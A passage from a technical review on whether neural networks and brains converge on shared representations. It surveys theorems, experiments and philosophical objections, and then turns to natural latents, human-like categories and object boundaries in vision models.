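Another approach is to choose images on which the models disagree. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explains that ordinary photographs often cannot distinguish rival models because all of them perform well. His example is an ambiguous digit that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. People's answers show which model is closer to human vision.

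Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) compares leading models that appeared to predict brain activity equally well on existing tests. The researchers had each model generate images intended to control the firing of neurons precisely, then showed the images to monkeys while recording from their brains. This test revealed differences between the models that their similar scores on ordinary images did not show, which weakens the argument that models whose scores plateau at the same level share a representation.

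The question about the body bears more directly on whether boundaries are independent of the observer. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body shapes what the brain does, because the brain can sense and act only through the body. How an animal moves also determines what it senses next. A monkey might group branches by whether it can hold them, a distinction that training a network on labelled photographs does not reward. If much of the visual cortex serves such purposes, training on more photographs would not close the gap between models and brain responses.

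Existing comparisons can hardly test the effect of having a body, since the subjects mostly lie or sit still and view pictures they cannot act on. Gokce and colleagues note that video models predict some responses better than still-image models do, particularly in areas sensitive to motion. This suggests that part of the gap between models and brain responses comes from leaving out change over time, which a model can learn about without a body. To isolate the body's effect, researchers could train two networks on the same video, let only one of them control the camera, and compare both with recordings from freely moving animals.

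## Separating the structure of the world from shared data and design

Two learners may form similar representations because there are few good ways to represent the world, or because people gave them the same data, architecture or objective. Both explanations predict most of the similarity described so far. Distinguishing them requires a theory of what drives convergence and experiments that change one cause at a time.

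### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why better models would become more alike:

- More tasks leave fewer solutions. Cao and Yamins called this the contravariance principle in 2024: the harder the goal, the smaller the set of solutions.
- Larger models come closer to the optimum. If one representation is best, two small networks may both miss it in different ways, while two large ones can both reach it.
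- Training favours simple solutions. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested the effect of more tasks in a small, controllable world of 5,075 real cities and their coordinates. Transformers learned to answer questions about the cities, such as the distance between two of them or the area of the triangle formed by three. The models received numbered labels for the cities, not their coordinates.

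Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways, although nearly all answered accurately. The distance task, for example, produced thread-like shapes, while the angle task produced a flat sheet. Models trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Their average CKA levelled off at about 0.85 in three of the four layers Park compared. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation formed a recognisable map of the world.

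Since the single-task models were also accurate, the number of tasks, not competence, made the difference here. But all the models had the same architecture, and every task was a calculation on the same coordinates, so a map was bound to help with every task. The experiment doesn't show whether real tasks have as much in common.

The seven-task model seemed to have a single map, but further training did not always update that map for every task. Park also added 100 invented cities to the model's world. After further training on distances to the new cities, the model could use them only in distance questions. Training on angles carried over to the other tasks much better.

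Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn the contravariance principle into theorems. These matter here because they concern individual units, which a rotation can hide. Many networks apply a cut-off to each entry of a vector that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the rotated dog-and-leash encoding, a leash alone was (−0.71, 0.71), which the cut-off changes to (0, 0.71). The original encoding has no negative entries, so it stays as it was. If we include a picture with neither object, at (0, 0), no linear map can now turn one set of points into the other. Two networks that match up to a linear map both before and after the cut-off must therefore match unit by unit, at least for the units whose cut-offs affect the task. The share of matching units in a layer is at least

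m ÷ d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number that the task requires.

A further theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two of them match at the last layer, they almost always match at the earlier layers too. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but they leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal. Many networks have far more units than a task needs, which makes m ÷ d small and the guarantee weak. In transformers, researchers usually compare the running vector that passes from block to block, and the theorems do not fix its individual entries.

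The argument from larger models has a gap. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study models that choose among possible answers, including classifiers and language models. Earlier identifiability results, which are results about how far a model's behaviour determines what is inside it, had shown that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors are varied enough, an invertible linear map connects their representations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same, however small the difference. For example, two classifiers can both answer "dog" with almost complete certainty while one places dogs beside wolves and the other places them beside boats.

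Image classifiers with similarly good performance sometimes differed in this way. But in experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, as Huh and colleagues would predict. Coming close to the optimum is not enough to make models alike, so something else about large networks must help make their representations similar.

A preference for simple solutions could help, and there is some evidence that it does. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues described earlier, pairs of autoencoders agreed on distances only when trained with weight decay, a penalty that favours small weights. But what counts as simple depends on the network, so two models with the same architecture may agree because the same solutions are simple for both. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists identifiability results for several other training methods, but these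 results all assume that a suitable process generated the data. The paper also notes that nobody fully knows in which settings convergence occurs.

### What contrastive learners converge to

Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation would be, for one family of learners. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell real pairs, which occurred close together in time, from random ones. Suppose half the pairs are real. Let P(a, b) be the probability that a real pair consists of a and then b, and P(a) and P(b) the probabilities of each alone. The odds that the pair (a, b) is real are then

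P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)).

The logarithm of these odds is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is positive if two things occur together more often than chance would bring them together, and negative if they do so less often. The learner estimates the log odds from the inner product of its two vectors, so after ideal training

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + constant.

The learner's kernel, its table of inner products, is thus a table of PMI values.

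Suppose each event in the world has exactly one image and one description, and no two events share either. Renaming events does not change how often they occur together. A learner that receives only images and one that receives only descriptions will therefore learn the same table, without being compared during training.

For example, a world might have four events, a dog, a leash, a cat and a boat, each with probability 0.25. If dog and leash occur together with probability 0.15, their PMI is ln(0.15 ÷ 0.0625), or about 0.88. If cat and leash occur together with probability 0.03, the PMI of cat and leash is ln(0.03 ÷ 0.0625), or about −0.73. A camera distinguishes all four events, but captions might use the one word "pet" for both animals. The pet would then have probability 0.5 and occur with the leash with probability 0.18, so their PMI would be ln(0.18 ÷ 0.125), or about 0.36.

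| Pair | PMI from photographs | PMI from captions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and leash | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Cat and leash | −0.73 | 0.36 |

A sensor that loses information changes the target of learning, so neither more captions nor a larger network would bring the text learner closer to the vision learner. The text learner has made no mistake. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof holds strictly only for one-to-one observations. Longer captions raise similarity, as expected on this account, but no caption can distinguish every pair of events that a photograph can.

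The target also depends on who collects the data. In a town where dogs roam freely, dog and leash might occur together with probability 0.05, which gives a PMI of −0.22. An ideal learner would then place dog and leash further apart than before, although the dogs and leashes themselves are the same. Two models trained on photographs from the same websites are both influenced by such habits as well as by the animals themselves.

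### Paired views and the theorem of October 2026

Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun give a proof for another kind of learner in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to two inputs that its designer has paired, called views. A second rule stops it from giving everything the same vector: across all the data, each entry must have mean 0 and variance 1, and the entries must be uncorrelated. If h(z) is the vector for scene z, training minimises

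average of ‖h(z) − h(z′)‖² over the paired scenes z and z′.

In the proof, we assume that every photograph and every caption determines its scene, and that the designers pair the same scenes for both models. If we replace each input by the scene behind it, the two training problems become the same problem. If that problem has only one solution, apart from rotations, both models must find it.

Designers often train models on pairs of pieces from one observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two fragments of a caption. The crops share their lighting and the fragments share their wording, so training encourages the model to encode features that the other modality lacks. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs bad views, and they call two independent observations of one scene good views. Next-word prediction resembles training on bad views because it pairs the beginning of a document with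 its continuation.

To test this, they trained the same text network on the same texts in three ways. They then measured each version's similarity to the vision model DINOv2 as the average share of ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common.

| Training method | Captions of 29,000 Flickr photographs | Texts of 940 million web images |
|---|---|---|
| Good views: two descriptions of one picture | 0.232 | 0.184 |
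| Bad views: two altered copies or fragments of one text | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Next-word prediction | 0.122 | 0.111 |

Scores in the first column are from 1,000 Flickr pairs, and those in the second are from the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs of the 2024 experiment. On the Wikipedia pairs, the good-view network, with 109 million parameters, scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B (0.154), a language model about 660 times its size. A good-view network trained on 21.6 million samples scored about the same as a next-word model trained on 900 million, or 42 times as many. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the next-word model used about 14 times as much text. Grouping related captions was not enough to produce the gain, since giving the next-word model two captions of the same photograph in a row raised its Flickr score only from 0.122 to 0.132.

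The choice of views therefore raised similarity more than scale did. This is consistent with the idea that two senses can lead to one representation of a scene, but someone has to decide what counts as the same scene. People wrote several captions for each Flickr photograph. For the web images, an image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced that model's descriptions with paraphrases from a model given only the text, and similarity fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

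A test with video clarifies the role of design. Similarity between image and text models was highest when both learned from good views (0.067) and lowest when neither did (0.039). But DINOv2, which learned from crops, was more similar to an image model whose designers had also chosen crops as views (0.144) than to one trained on different frames of a clip (0.132).

The theorem has also run into trouble. Xin Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that if both views always show exactly the same scene, the problem usually has many solutions. Consider two one-number encodings of the four events:

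| | Dog | Leash | Cat | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Encoding 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Each encoding gives the same number to any two views of a dog, so each has zero error. Each also has mean 0 and variance 1. Both are therefore perfect solutions, yet they are uncorrelated. With 60 scenes and vectors of eight entries, the set of perfect solutions has 436 dimensions, while the rotations of a single solution form a set with only 28.

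This objection does not apply to the theorem if the pairs also connect different but related scenes, such as a dog asleep and the same dog awake. Some encodings then perform worse than others, and one may be best. Xin Li accepts that the experiments show an effect of view quality, but argues that the theorem does not explain them, since a caption never determines its whole scene. Something must still have led the networks to similar solutions. It could be overlap between the captions of different pictures, or shared design, since both the text networks and DINOv2 are transformers.

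Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, finds a problem with the rule that keeps vectors apart. The experiments used a version that pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. When there are few scenes, a model that encodes only the scene produces few distinct vectors, which fit that distribution poorly. Encoding irrelevant details as well, such as wording, improves the fit by spreading the vectors out. In Xu's artificial worlds, every best solution keeps some of these details even though all the views are good.

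Xu also shows that a representation can match the scene better and still be worse for prediction. In a task where the next word depended partly on details outside the scene, a JEPA matched the scene much more closely than a next-word model did, but a simple classifier trained on the JEPA's vectors had a higher prediction error (0.67 against 0.39). When those details did not affect the next word, the JEPA did slightly better. The features that separate a language model from a vision model may therefore be useful for predicting text, and further improvement need not remove them.

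### Shared attributes with different weights

If models agree on which things are neighbours but much less on distances, as Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues found, a good theory should explain the difference. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models share a list of which attributes each thing has. They write a model's vector for input X as

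f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise.

Z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes, such as "animal" or "outdoors", are present in X, and it is the same for every model. M gives each attribute a strength, ⊙ multiplies Z and M entry by entry, and A assigns each attribute a direction in the model's space. M and A depend on the model and its training. Two dogs share many attributes, so their representations are close together in any good model, but how close depends on M and so varies between models.

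Three results support this account. Representations from sparse autoencoders were often more similar across vision and language than the original vectors were. Subtracting each model's average vector and scaling all vectors to the same length also made models more similar, as expected if some of the difference comes from model-specific bias. Finally, frequent English words had more similar representations across models than rare words did. The noise seemed to shrink with the square root of frequency, as it does in ordinary statistical estimates, so a word used four times as often would have half the noise.

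If the account is right, it supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the models share attributes and not only geometry. But the equation assumes that Z is the same for all models and does not specify where Z comes from. The models could share attributes because those attributes exist in the world or because people keep mentioning them. The effect of word frequency does not distinguish between these explanations, since people decide how often to write a word.

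### Controls for shared data, architecture and preferences

Human-made data is the most obvious rival explanation for convergence, and the hardest to remove. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that completely independent training data is unattainable for today's large models. It calls models independent if they differ in architecture, objective and data selection, even when their sources overlap. As its main controls, it compares vision models with language models, which have little training data in common, and trained models with untrained networks. It treats how to separate shared data from shared world structure as an open question.

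Comparing vision models with language models rules out copied training examples as an explanation for convergence, but not common habits of selection, since people photograph and describe the same things. Park's models also avoid copied examples, and we know that the coordinates produced their data. However, their world is artificial, and a person chose the tasks.

Evidence about architecture is mixed, as the contrast between the world models of Li and colleagues and the 162 vision models showed. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architecture family predicted the similarity of language models better than developer or data source. But models with the same architecture also tend to share data and training methods, so the effect of architecture is hard to isolate outside controlled experiments.

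In the language-model study, concepts from the same topic formed clear clusters in three of the four models, but synonyms with quite different wording did so in only one. If the models had converged on meanings, the synonyms should have clustered at least as clearly. The pattern fits learning from which words appear near each other in the training data, as we would expect from the PMI derivation.

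Untrained networks are a useful control only with the right similarity measure. Usama and Chang found high similarity between their untrained language models, which they attribute to shared architecture, whereas untrained models scored near zero in the displacement study. A measure that scores untrained networks near zero is better suited to detecting what training adds, but it still cannot show whether the networks learned the structure of the world or the habits of the people who recorded it.

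Huh and colleagues acknowledge that designers' preferences may contribute to convergence. Researchers often want systems that reason as people do, and may abandon designs that work differently. Available hardware also favours some designs, an effect called the hardware lottery. If researchers mostly publish models that do well on tasks chosen by people, even a large survey samples only the part of the range of possible models that people prefer. Huh and colleagues add that a system built for one narrow purpose might do best with shortcuts that no general model shares.

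| Rival cause | Control | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The same training examples | Give models different data about one world | Still similar in Park's city world, where all the models had one architecture |
| Human selection of what to record | Train on data that people neither chose nor described | Not yet separated from world structure in large models |
| Similar architecture | Keep data and objective fixed and vary the design | Little effect in one group of image classifiers, a lasting gap in world models |
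| Designers' choice of objective | Keep data and architecture fixed and vary the objective | Large effects, including the effect of good and bad views |
| Preference for human-like systems | Include designs that researchers rejected, or choose designs at random | No direct test in these studies |

With the data and architecture fixed, changing the objective a designer sets for a model can roughly double its similarity to another model. This is the clearest result in the table, and it counts against a strong reading of convergence. Increasing scale does not remove the dependence on objectives, at least over the range researchers have tested.

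### Whether the mathematics reaches beyond the data

Even perfect controls would leave a philosophical objection. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts that models converge but denies that the mathematics supports Plato's picture. Kernels compare relations between inputs, and the PMI derivation ends in a statistic about how often observations occur together. Neither refers to an ideal object behind the data. The paper draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy and instead treats categories as useful compressions whose members overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. On this reading, human practice, under physical constraints, connects pictures with words, so the shared geometry reflects current practice and will change when that practice changes.

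Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity does not determine what a state represents. They use a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog. The state could represent dogs, or it could represent both dogs and badly lit horses. Two networks could share the state, including its errors, and their similarity score would be equally high under either interpretation. Landau and Keren think that what the state represents depends on how later parts of the system use it and what counts as success for the system. Without that information, they argue, convergence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

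Tests that move a vector from one model to another partly meet this demand. When a recipient model uses a donor's vector for France to answer "Paris", the vector helps produce the answer as well as having a position in the representation space. But such tests do not separate France itself from everything that occurs with it in the training text.

Relations alone may not show which item is which. Suppose that dog and leash are as similar as cat and boat, and that all the other pairs are equally dissimilar. Swapping dog with cat and leash with boat then leaves every similarity unchanged. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) proves that no sample size or search method can resolve such a case. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) extends this result to continuous spaces. Points spread evenly over a sphere look the same after any rotation, but three suitable clusters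 of unequal weight allow only one match. Real concepts are probably uneven enough to allow a unique match in many cases, since researchers have matched some images to words without any known pairs.

Huh and colleagues anticipate part of the philosophical objection in a footnote. They note that, on one reading of Plato, the joint distribution of observations is itself the reality, with no world state behind it. This reading makes their hypothesis consistent with its mathematics but gives up much of what the natural abstraction hypothesis needs, because the joint distribution differs between a town with leash laws and one without, and both differ from the distribution of what a photographer records.

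A stronger reply is based on what happens when somebody acts. Some statistics, such as how often dogs appear with leashes, change with the source of the data. Others stay the same because they follow from how the world works. A dog's legs move with it in every town, but its leash stays behind if someone unclips it. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a mathematical object suited to this idea, a transducer, which assigns probabilities to the observations that would follow each possible sequence of interventions. Two learners whose internal models matched in this sense would agree on the effects of interventions, including in situations their data rarely showed. Their agreement would therefore extend beyond the sample, although it would still depend on which actions and observations were available to them.

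The reply answers the objection in principle, but most of the evidence for convergence comes from photographs and text, which the learner observes without acting on anything. The world-model study comes closer because its models predict the effects of actions, but its convolutional network often reached the goal in the maze without coming to resemble the other models. A direct test would train one learner on data in which dogs nearly always wear leashes and another on data in which they almost never do. The distance between the vectors for dogs and leashes should differ between the two learners. If the dog's boundary comes from the world, both learners should still treat the tail, but not the leash, as part of the dog.

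## Testing agreement on boundaries themselves

Two learners can agree on which things are most alike and still divide them in different places.

### Six animals and two ways to divide them

Suppose two models each place six animals on a line: a mouse (a), a rat (b), two bats (c and d), and two birds (e and f).

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 21 |
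| Model B | 0 | 1 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 21 |

Every animal has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the neighbour score at k = 1 is 1, the maximum. At k = 2 it is 0.83. The minimum spanning trees also match, since both link the animals in the order a, b, c, d, e, f.

K-means, a common clustering method, divides each model's animals into two groups so that the total squared distance from the animals to their group's average is as small as possible. In model A, the bats go with the mouse and the rat, which gives the groups abcd and ef. In model B, they go with the birds, which gives ab and cdef.

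The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two groupings agree:

ARI = (S − E) ÷ (M − E).

S is the number of pairs that both groupings put together, E is the number expected by chance for groups of these sizes, and M is the average number of pairs that each grouping puts together. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Here each grouping puts 7 of the 15 possible pairs together, so M is 7 and E is 7 × 7 ÷ 15, or 3.27. The groupings share only three pairs (the two rodents, the two bats and the two birds), so S is 3. The index is therefore (3 − 3.27) ÷ (7 − 3.27), or −0.07, which is no better than chance.

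Measures that use all the distances do detect a difference, with a linear CKA of 0.52 and a Pearson RSA of 0.24. Both models link the same animals, but the links differ in length. The gap between the rat and the nearest bat is 2 in model A and 16 in model B. In vision and language models, You and colleagues found the same pattern. Differences in distance can therefore move a category boundary even if every small group stays together.

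With three groups, both models give rodents, bats and birds, and the ARI is 1. But identical distances would not determine the number of groups, so two learners with the same geometry could still draw different boundaries if one needs two groups and the other needs three.

### Natural latents

Clustering finds groups in a representation but does not explain why another learner should find the same ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a match. A latent is a quantity that a learner infers instead of observing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what a learner observes. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

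- Mediation: the parts are independent given the latent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part from the other.
- Redundancy: each part is enough on its own to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can infer the temperature of the whole gas from a small chunk, and once we know the temperature, knowing the molecules in one chunk barely helps us predict those in a distant chunk. The colour of a bicycle meets the redundancy condition, since we can infer it from any small patch of a picture of the bicycle. It probably fails the mediation condition, because the patches also share the lighting.

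The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, whose latents may be completely different. It makes three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- They divide their observations into these same two parts.
- Each learner's latent meets the mediation condition.

Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If her latent is a function of Bob's, anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

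The proof starts from mediation, which means that everything the two parts have in common passes through Bob's latent. By redundancy, each part reveals Alice's latent, so its value is one of the things they have in common, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each meets the mediation condition. For Alice to be guaranteed that Bob's latent determines hers, this must hold for both choices, so each part must determine her latent on its own.

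Suppose half the coins in a jar land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. Alice draws one coin and records two batches of 1,000 flips. The batches are independent given the kind of coin, and either batch reveals the kind almost with certainty, so the kind is a natural latent. Bob might instead describe the coin by its weight distribution or the machine that made it. If his description accounts for everything the two batches have in common, it must also reveal the kind of coin.

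Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case to show how the theorem handles approximation. The coin's chance of heads can now be anything from 0 to 1, and a learner records only whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch. Two batches of 1,000 flips nearly always have the same majority, except when the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem limits how uncertain someone who knows the coin's exact bias can be about the majority:

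error in mediation + 2 × error in redundancy = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The bias therefore nearly always determines the majority, but not the reverse. The majority is not a natural latent because it fails the mediation condition. Even if we already know that most flips were heads, seeing 900 heads in one batch lets us predict about 900 in another.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already divide their observations in the same way, which is part of what a test of boundaries would have to establish. If both treat the dog's front half and back half as the two parts, the theorem can show that they share a summary of the dog, but not that either of them would pick out the dog as the thing to summarise.

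A natural latent also may not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each part determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate. Their error bound grows with the number of parts, so they suggest grouping many small observations into a few large ones. This is easy for coin flips, but for a scene it requires choosing which observations belong together.

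Finally, the guarantee covers only whether Alice's latent can be worked out from Bob's, and Bob may never do so. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect learners to use natural latents anyway. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what the parts have in common, which suits a learner with limited capacity. It is also the largest summary that every part reveals, which suits a learner that must cope when some inputs are missing. Wentworth and Lorell present these as intuitions and do not prove that learners will converge.

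*Natural Abstractions* criticises the wider programme's progress, relevance to alignment and research methods. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis itself and, by its author's account, covers much the same ground as an earlier post, "Natural abstractions are observer-dependent". The theorem is compatible with abstractions depending on the observer, because its guarantee does not apply to a learner whose sensors observe something other than X₁ and X₂.

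### Categories in people and vision models

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) compared human and machine categories directly in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, later published in *Nature* (Google DeepMind, 2025). They tested vision models against the judgements of 473 people. In each trial, people saw three images and chose the odd one out. A model's choice was the image left after pairing the two it represented as most similar.

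Coarse trials used things from broadly different categories, fine trials used things from one category, and boundary trials tested whether people and models detected the border between categories. The figures for people are the average agreement between one person and the majority of the others. Guessing would give 33 per cent agreement.

| Trial | People | Standard models | The same models after training on human-like judgements |
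|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Boundary | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

The best standard models matched people at category borders about as well as people matched one another. They did worst on the coarse trials, where one model barely beat guessing. In that model, images of lizards were close to images of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. The model could presumably tell a lizard from a lime, but it did not group lizards with the other animals. The example of the six animals shows how small groups can match even when the larger division does not.

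Vision and language models agreed most on coarse structure, where "coarse" meant the few directions in which images vary most. In the coarse trials, the task is instead to judge which of three very different things are related, and people often disagree about that.

To make the models more human-like, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a "teacher" model to people's judgements of 1,854 objects. They then trained other models to reproduce the teacher's similarities on a much larger set of images. Afterwards, the models agreed with the majority on coarse trials more often than individual people did. This is possible because a majority is less noisy than one person. The models also became much more similar to one another.

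That last result supports the concern about shared human influence, since human judgements produced convergence that ordinary training had not. But the new structure also helped the models learn categories from a single labelled example, with accuracy rising in 32 of 40 comparisons. A hierarchy that helps with new tasks is more than an arbitrary human habit, although people had also defined the categories in those tasks.

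### Category breadth and typicality in language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, made a similar comparison for words. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology experiments of the 1970s. For more than 40 language models, they grouped the items' vectors with k-means and compared the groups with the human categories. Their main score, adjusted mutual information, works like the ARI but measures shared information instead of counting shared pairs.

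The agreement score, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 at the best layer. Model size mattered little. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, came close to current models. Human-like categories seem to follow from fairly simple statistics about which words occur together.

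Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories. A score of 0.55 supports a weaker conclusion, since many items are still in the wrong group. They also set the number of groups to match the number of human categories, so the test shows that models and people divide the items somewhat alike at a given breadth, but not that models would form categories of that breadth if the number weren't set in advance.

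The models matched people less well on how typical each item is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For each item, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for the category's name, then compared this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and reached 0.38 for a BERT model. The measure may partly explain the low correlations, because the vector for the word "bird" need not lie at the centre of the vectors for birds.

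Typicality matters for boundaries because atypical members lie near the edge. In one of the psychology experiments, people rated a dress as typical clothing and a "bandaid" as much less typical, and their judgements of membership were a matter of degree. If the human category has no sharp edge, a learner can agree with people about typical members and still disagree about many borderline cases.

Shani and colleagues also report that the models' groups are more efficient than human categories, based on a score that adds the spread within groups to the information needed to identify an item. Part of this advantage probably comes from the method, since k-means minimises the same kind of spread that the score penalises. Human categories also serve purposes that the score doesn't measure, such as reasoning about causes.

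### Objects in still images

All of these studies start with separate items. Vision transformers produce one vector for each small square, or patch, of an image, and researchers can examine these vectors to find out whether a model divides a scene into objects.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. For patch vectors x and y, it calculates

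score = xᵀWy + b,

and learns W and b from images in which people have marked the objects. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. The probe reached 90.2 per cent with the large version of DINOv2, 84.2 per cent with a model trained on image labels, 82.9 per cent with CLIP and only 76.3 per cent with MAE, which learns to fill in missing parts of images. Removing this information from a model's vectors made the model perform worse, so it appears to use the information.

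However, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, shows that the high accuracy depends partly on the distance between patches. Two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can do well by linking neighbours. For two patches of the same object at distance d, the probability that the probe links them follows

P = a × e^(−d/λ) + c,

where λ sets how quickly the link weakens and c is a floor that remains at any distance. For large objects in DINOv3, the probability fell from 0.74 for the closest patches to 0.50 for the furthest. If the model represented the object as one unit, distance would make no difference.

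The floor seems to reflect the category more than the individual object. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points less likely to separate patches on two objects of the same class, such as two dogs side by side, than patches on objects of different classes. Singal also found that the probe linked a part to its whole, such as a handle to its mug, as often as it linked two patches of the whole. These models therefore represent something between "nearby and similar" and "one object", which is enough to find most dogs but may not be enough to tell apart two dogs of the same breed.

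In *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) compared models with people at judging whether two dots on a photograph were on the same object. The 72 students they tested were right in 90 per cent of trials. The researchers then trained a small network to make the same judgement from each model's vectors at the two dots, using about 30,000 other examples.

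| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| DINOv3, transformer | 91.9% |
| DINOv2, transformer | 89.0% |
| Convolutional network trained to imitate DINOv3 | 86.7% |
| MAE, transformer | 80.7% |
| Transformers trained on image labels | 70.6–72.2% |
| Convolutional networks trained on image labels | 60.0–67.4% |

The training objective again matters more than the architecture. The ranking of objectives is less certain, since MAE does better than label-trained transformers in the study by Adeli and colleagues but worse in the study by Li, Salehi and colleagues. One likely reason is that Adeli and colleagues used only the last layer, whereas the same-object information in Li and colleagues' label-trained model was strongest less than halfway through its layers.

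Models that separated objects more clearly were also better at predicting which trials people would answer slowly. People took longer when the dots lay on parts with different textures or when several objects of one kind were present. A match in difficulty is stronger evidence than a match in answers alone. But the researchers had removed images in which the intended object was unclear, so the test shows that people and the best models agree where people already agree with one another. It provides little evidence about cases where a boundary could reasonably be drawn elsewhere.

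Those cases are common. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026), a review, notes that a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many smaller surfaces, and that learning to reconstruct images does not favour any of these. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) encountered the problem when testing multimodal models, because a dot on a cat's ear could mark the ear or the cat. The researchers kept only images for which an existing segmentation model gave consistent answers.

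Newer methods make the choice of grain explicit. With *UnSAMv2* (2025), a user picks a point and sets a number for the grain, and raising the number expands the region from a part to a whole. The model learned this without human labels. *Diffuse2Seg* (2026) extracts regions at several grains from image generators, also without labels, although it sometimes splits up large areas such as the sky. These results suggest that images contain a hierarchy of good boundaries, from which the user chooses a level.

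### Objects that move together

Motion gives a reason to prefer one level. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke found that infants in their first months treat things that move as a unit as objects. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, built a model called SpelkeNet to find such units in photographs. It learned from videos to predict how each part of a picture might move, and nobody gave it the outlines of objects. To find an object, the researchers proceed as follows:

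1. Choose a point that the model considers likely to move.
2. Tell the model that the camera is still and that this point moves in a certain direction, a "virtual poke".
3. Have the model predict how the rest of the picture moves, several times for each of eight directions.
4. Average how far each pixel moves in the direction of the poke, and keep the pixels above a threshold.

Averaging is necessary because a poke can have several outcomes. For example, if someone's hand moves, the rest of their body may or may not move with it.

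The researchers tested the method on 500 photographs and scored each result as the area shared by the predicted and correct regions, divided by the total area they cover. SpelkeNet scored 0.68, compared with 0.62 for SAM2, which learned from outlined regions, and 0.49 for the large DINOv2 model. SAM2 often picked out logos and other parts that do not move separately, while DINO models merged objects of the same kind.

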